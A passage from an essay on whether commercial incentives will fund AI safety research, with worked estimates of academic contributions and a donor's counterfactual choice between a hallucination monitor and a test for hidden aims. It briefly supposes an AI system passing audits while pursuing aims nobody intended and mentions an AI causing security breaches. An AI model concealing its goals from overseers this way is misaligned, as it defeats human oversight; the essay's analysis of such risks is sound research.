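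Others reply that companies will stop this research when customers are satisfied. An AI system could meet its targets, please the board and pass the best audit people can design while pursuing aims nobody intended. Buyers would be reasonably happy with it, so the developer would see no fault to fix. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% shows how this could happen, although in that case Anthropic investigated further.

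Another objection is that commercial work may come too late. Companies may eventually spend enormous sums on these problems, but a field takes time to grow from a handful of people to thousands, and AI may advance quickly once the need is obvious. People who start early can train others and find out which approaches fail. On this view, heavy spending later may be a reason to work on a problem now, because early results affect how people spend the money.

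The harm from commercial neglect also depends on whether methods can replace one another. If companies neglect one way of supervising advanced AI but develop another that does the same job, little is lost. But a model needs both robustness and acceptable aims. If companies supply only robustness, they get a system that reliably pursues the wrong aims, and spending more on robustness won't correct them.

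Commercial incentives therefore seem likely to lead to much of the work on visible failures, and the disagreement is mostly about failures that look like success. The main counterargument is that researchers can help solve a problem without trying to.

### Adding up academic research

A member of the effective altruism movement estimated how much ordinary academic research contributes to safety, and concluded that academics who weren't working on catastrophic risk might be contributing about as much as the people who were. The estimate uses counts from about 2018 to 2020, before chatbots drew far more people into the field, so its method is now more useful than its totals.

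Few researchers were dedicated to safety. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the main forum for alignment research, and 37 of them worked on alignment full time. A review of safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. By comparison, roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI.

Only a little of what those academics did would help with far more advanced AI. The estimate finds the relevant share, $R$, with

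$$R = C\,o\,t + S\,t.$$

The share of academic AI research that aims at capabilities is $C$, and the share that aims at the safety of current systems is $S$. The fraction of capabilities research that also helps make current systems safe is $o$, and the fraction of research on current safety that carries over to advanced AI is $t$.

To see how this works, take 90,000 academics and some invented shares. Let 80% of research aim at capabilities and 5% at current safety, with $o$ and $t$ both 10%. Then

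$$R = 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.013,$$

or 1.3%, which is equivalent to 1,170 full-time researchers. The estimate then applies a discount of 80%, on the grounds that people who aren't trying to solve a problem contribute less to its solution. That leaves the equivalent of 234 dedicated researchers, more than either count of the actual ones.

The result changes a great deal with two of the inputs:

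| Current safety work that carries over | Discount for not aiming at the problem | Equivalent dedicated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1,053 |
| 10% | 80% | 234 |
| 10% | 98% | 23 |
| 1% | 80% | 23 |

Nobody has measured the discount or the carry-over fraction well. The discount could conceivably be as low as 10% or as high as 98%. The carry-over fraction matters just as much, because it multiplies both parts of the formula. Someone who thinks advanced AI will pose entirely new problems would set it close to zero, and the number of academics would then make almost no difference.

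The estimate is conservative in other ways. It excludes all non-technical research, the best-known academic safety centres, and industry, which published about a tenth as many AI papers as academia. It also does not count the value of senior academics who can train newcomers and influence governments.

Critics mostly objected to the discount. One thought that dedicated researchers were producing about 70% of the value. If there were 200 of them, the other 30% would equal the work of about 86 more. Reducing 1,170 to 86 requires a discount of 93% rather than 80%. The same critic pointed out that the list of useful academic results had nine entries from two decades, while the dedicated field had produced in a single year two results that seemed more important. The nine were only examples, but a field that contributes as much as the estimate implies should have produced enough results for a longer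 list.

The person who made the estimate later said the numbers were probably wrong but the argument was sound. That seems fair, because a large field can contribute a lot even if little of its work is relevant, and counting only dedicated researchers overstates how neglected safety is. However, the academics would have done this research anyway. Similarly, most progress against ageing probably comes from medical research on other subjects, but a donor who wants to slow ageing still has to ask what an extra grant would change.

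### Two years early, or never

Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects that cost the same. The first, a better monitor for hallucinations, would prevent 120 units of harm over the next ten years if it were available today, but a company will release an equivalent in two years whatever the donor does. The second, a test for hidden aims, would prevent only 30 units over the same period, but no company will ever fund it.

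The donor gets credit for the monitor only until the company's version arrives. If $f$ is the share of the harm that would occur before then, the counterfactual values are

$$V_{\text{monitor}} = 120f, \qquad V_{\text{test}} = 30.$$

If harm is spread evenly over ten years, a fifth of it falls in the first two, so the monitor is worth 24. The test is then the better choice, even though the monitor does four times as much good in total. The monitor is the better choice when $f$ is above 25%.

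Changing one assumption at a time, and otherwise keeping the harm evenly spread, gives these values:

| Assumption | Monitor | Test for hidden aims |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 24 | 30 |
| The company takes three years instead of two | 36 | 30 |
| Half the harm comes in the first two years | 60 | 30 |
| The test has only a 50% chance of working | 24 | 15 |
| There is a 50% chance that companies fund the test after three years | 24 | 19.5 |

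In the last row, the test is worth 30 if companies never fund it and 9 if they do, which averages 19.5. The test is the better choice only if the donor is at least 71% sure that companies won't fund it. That is a lot of confidence, given that OpenAI tried to buy an interpretability company after its own AI caused security breaches.

Which of two projects is better to fund depends mainly on how much of the danger comes before companies would do the work themselves. A donor who expects most of it within two years should consider paying for things that companies will eventually build anyway, because they would otherwise arrive too late. If the danger is further off, getting the monitor sooner is worth less, and the donor's money does more good if spent on the test, provided that the test works and companies wouldn't develop it themselves.
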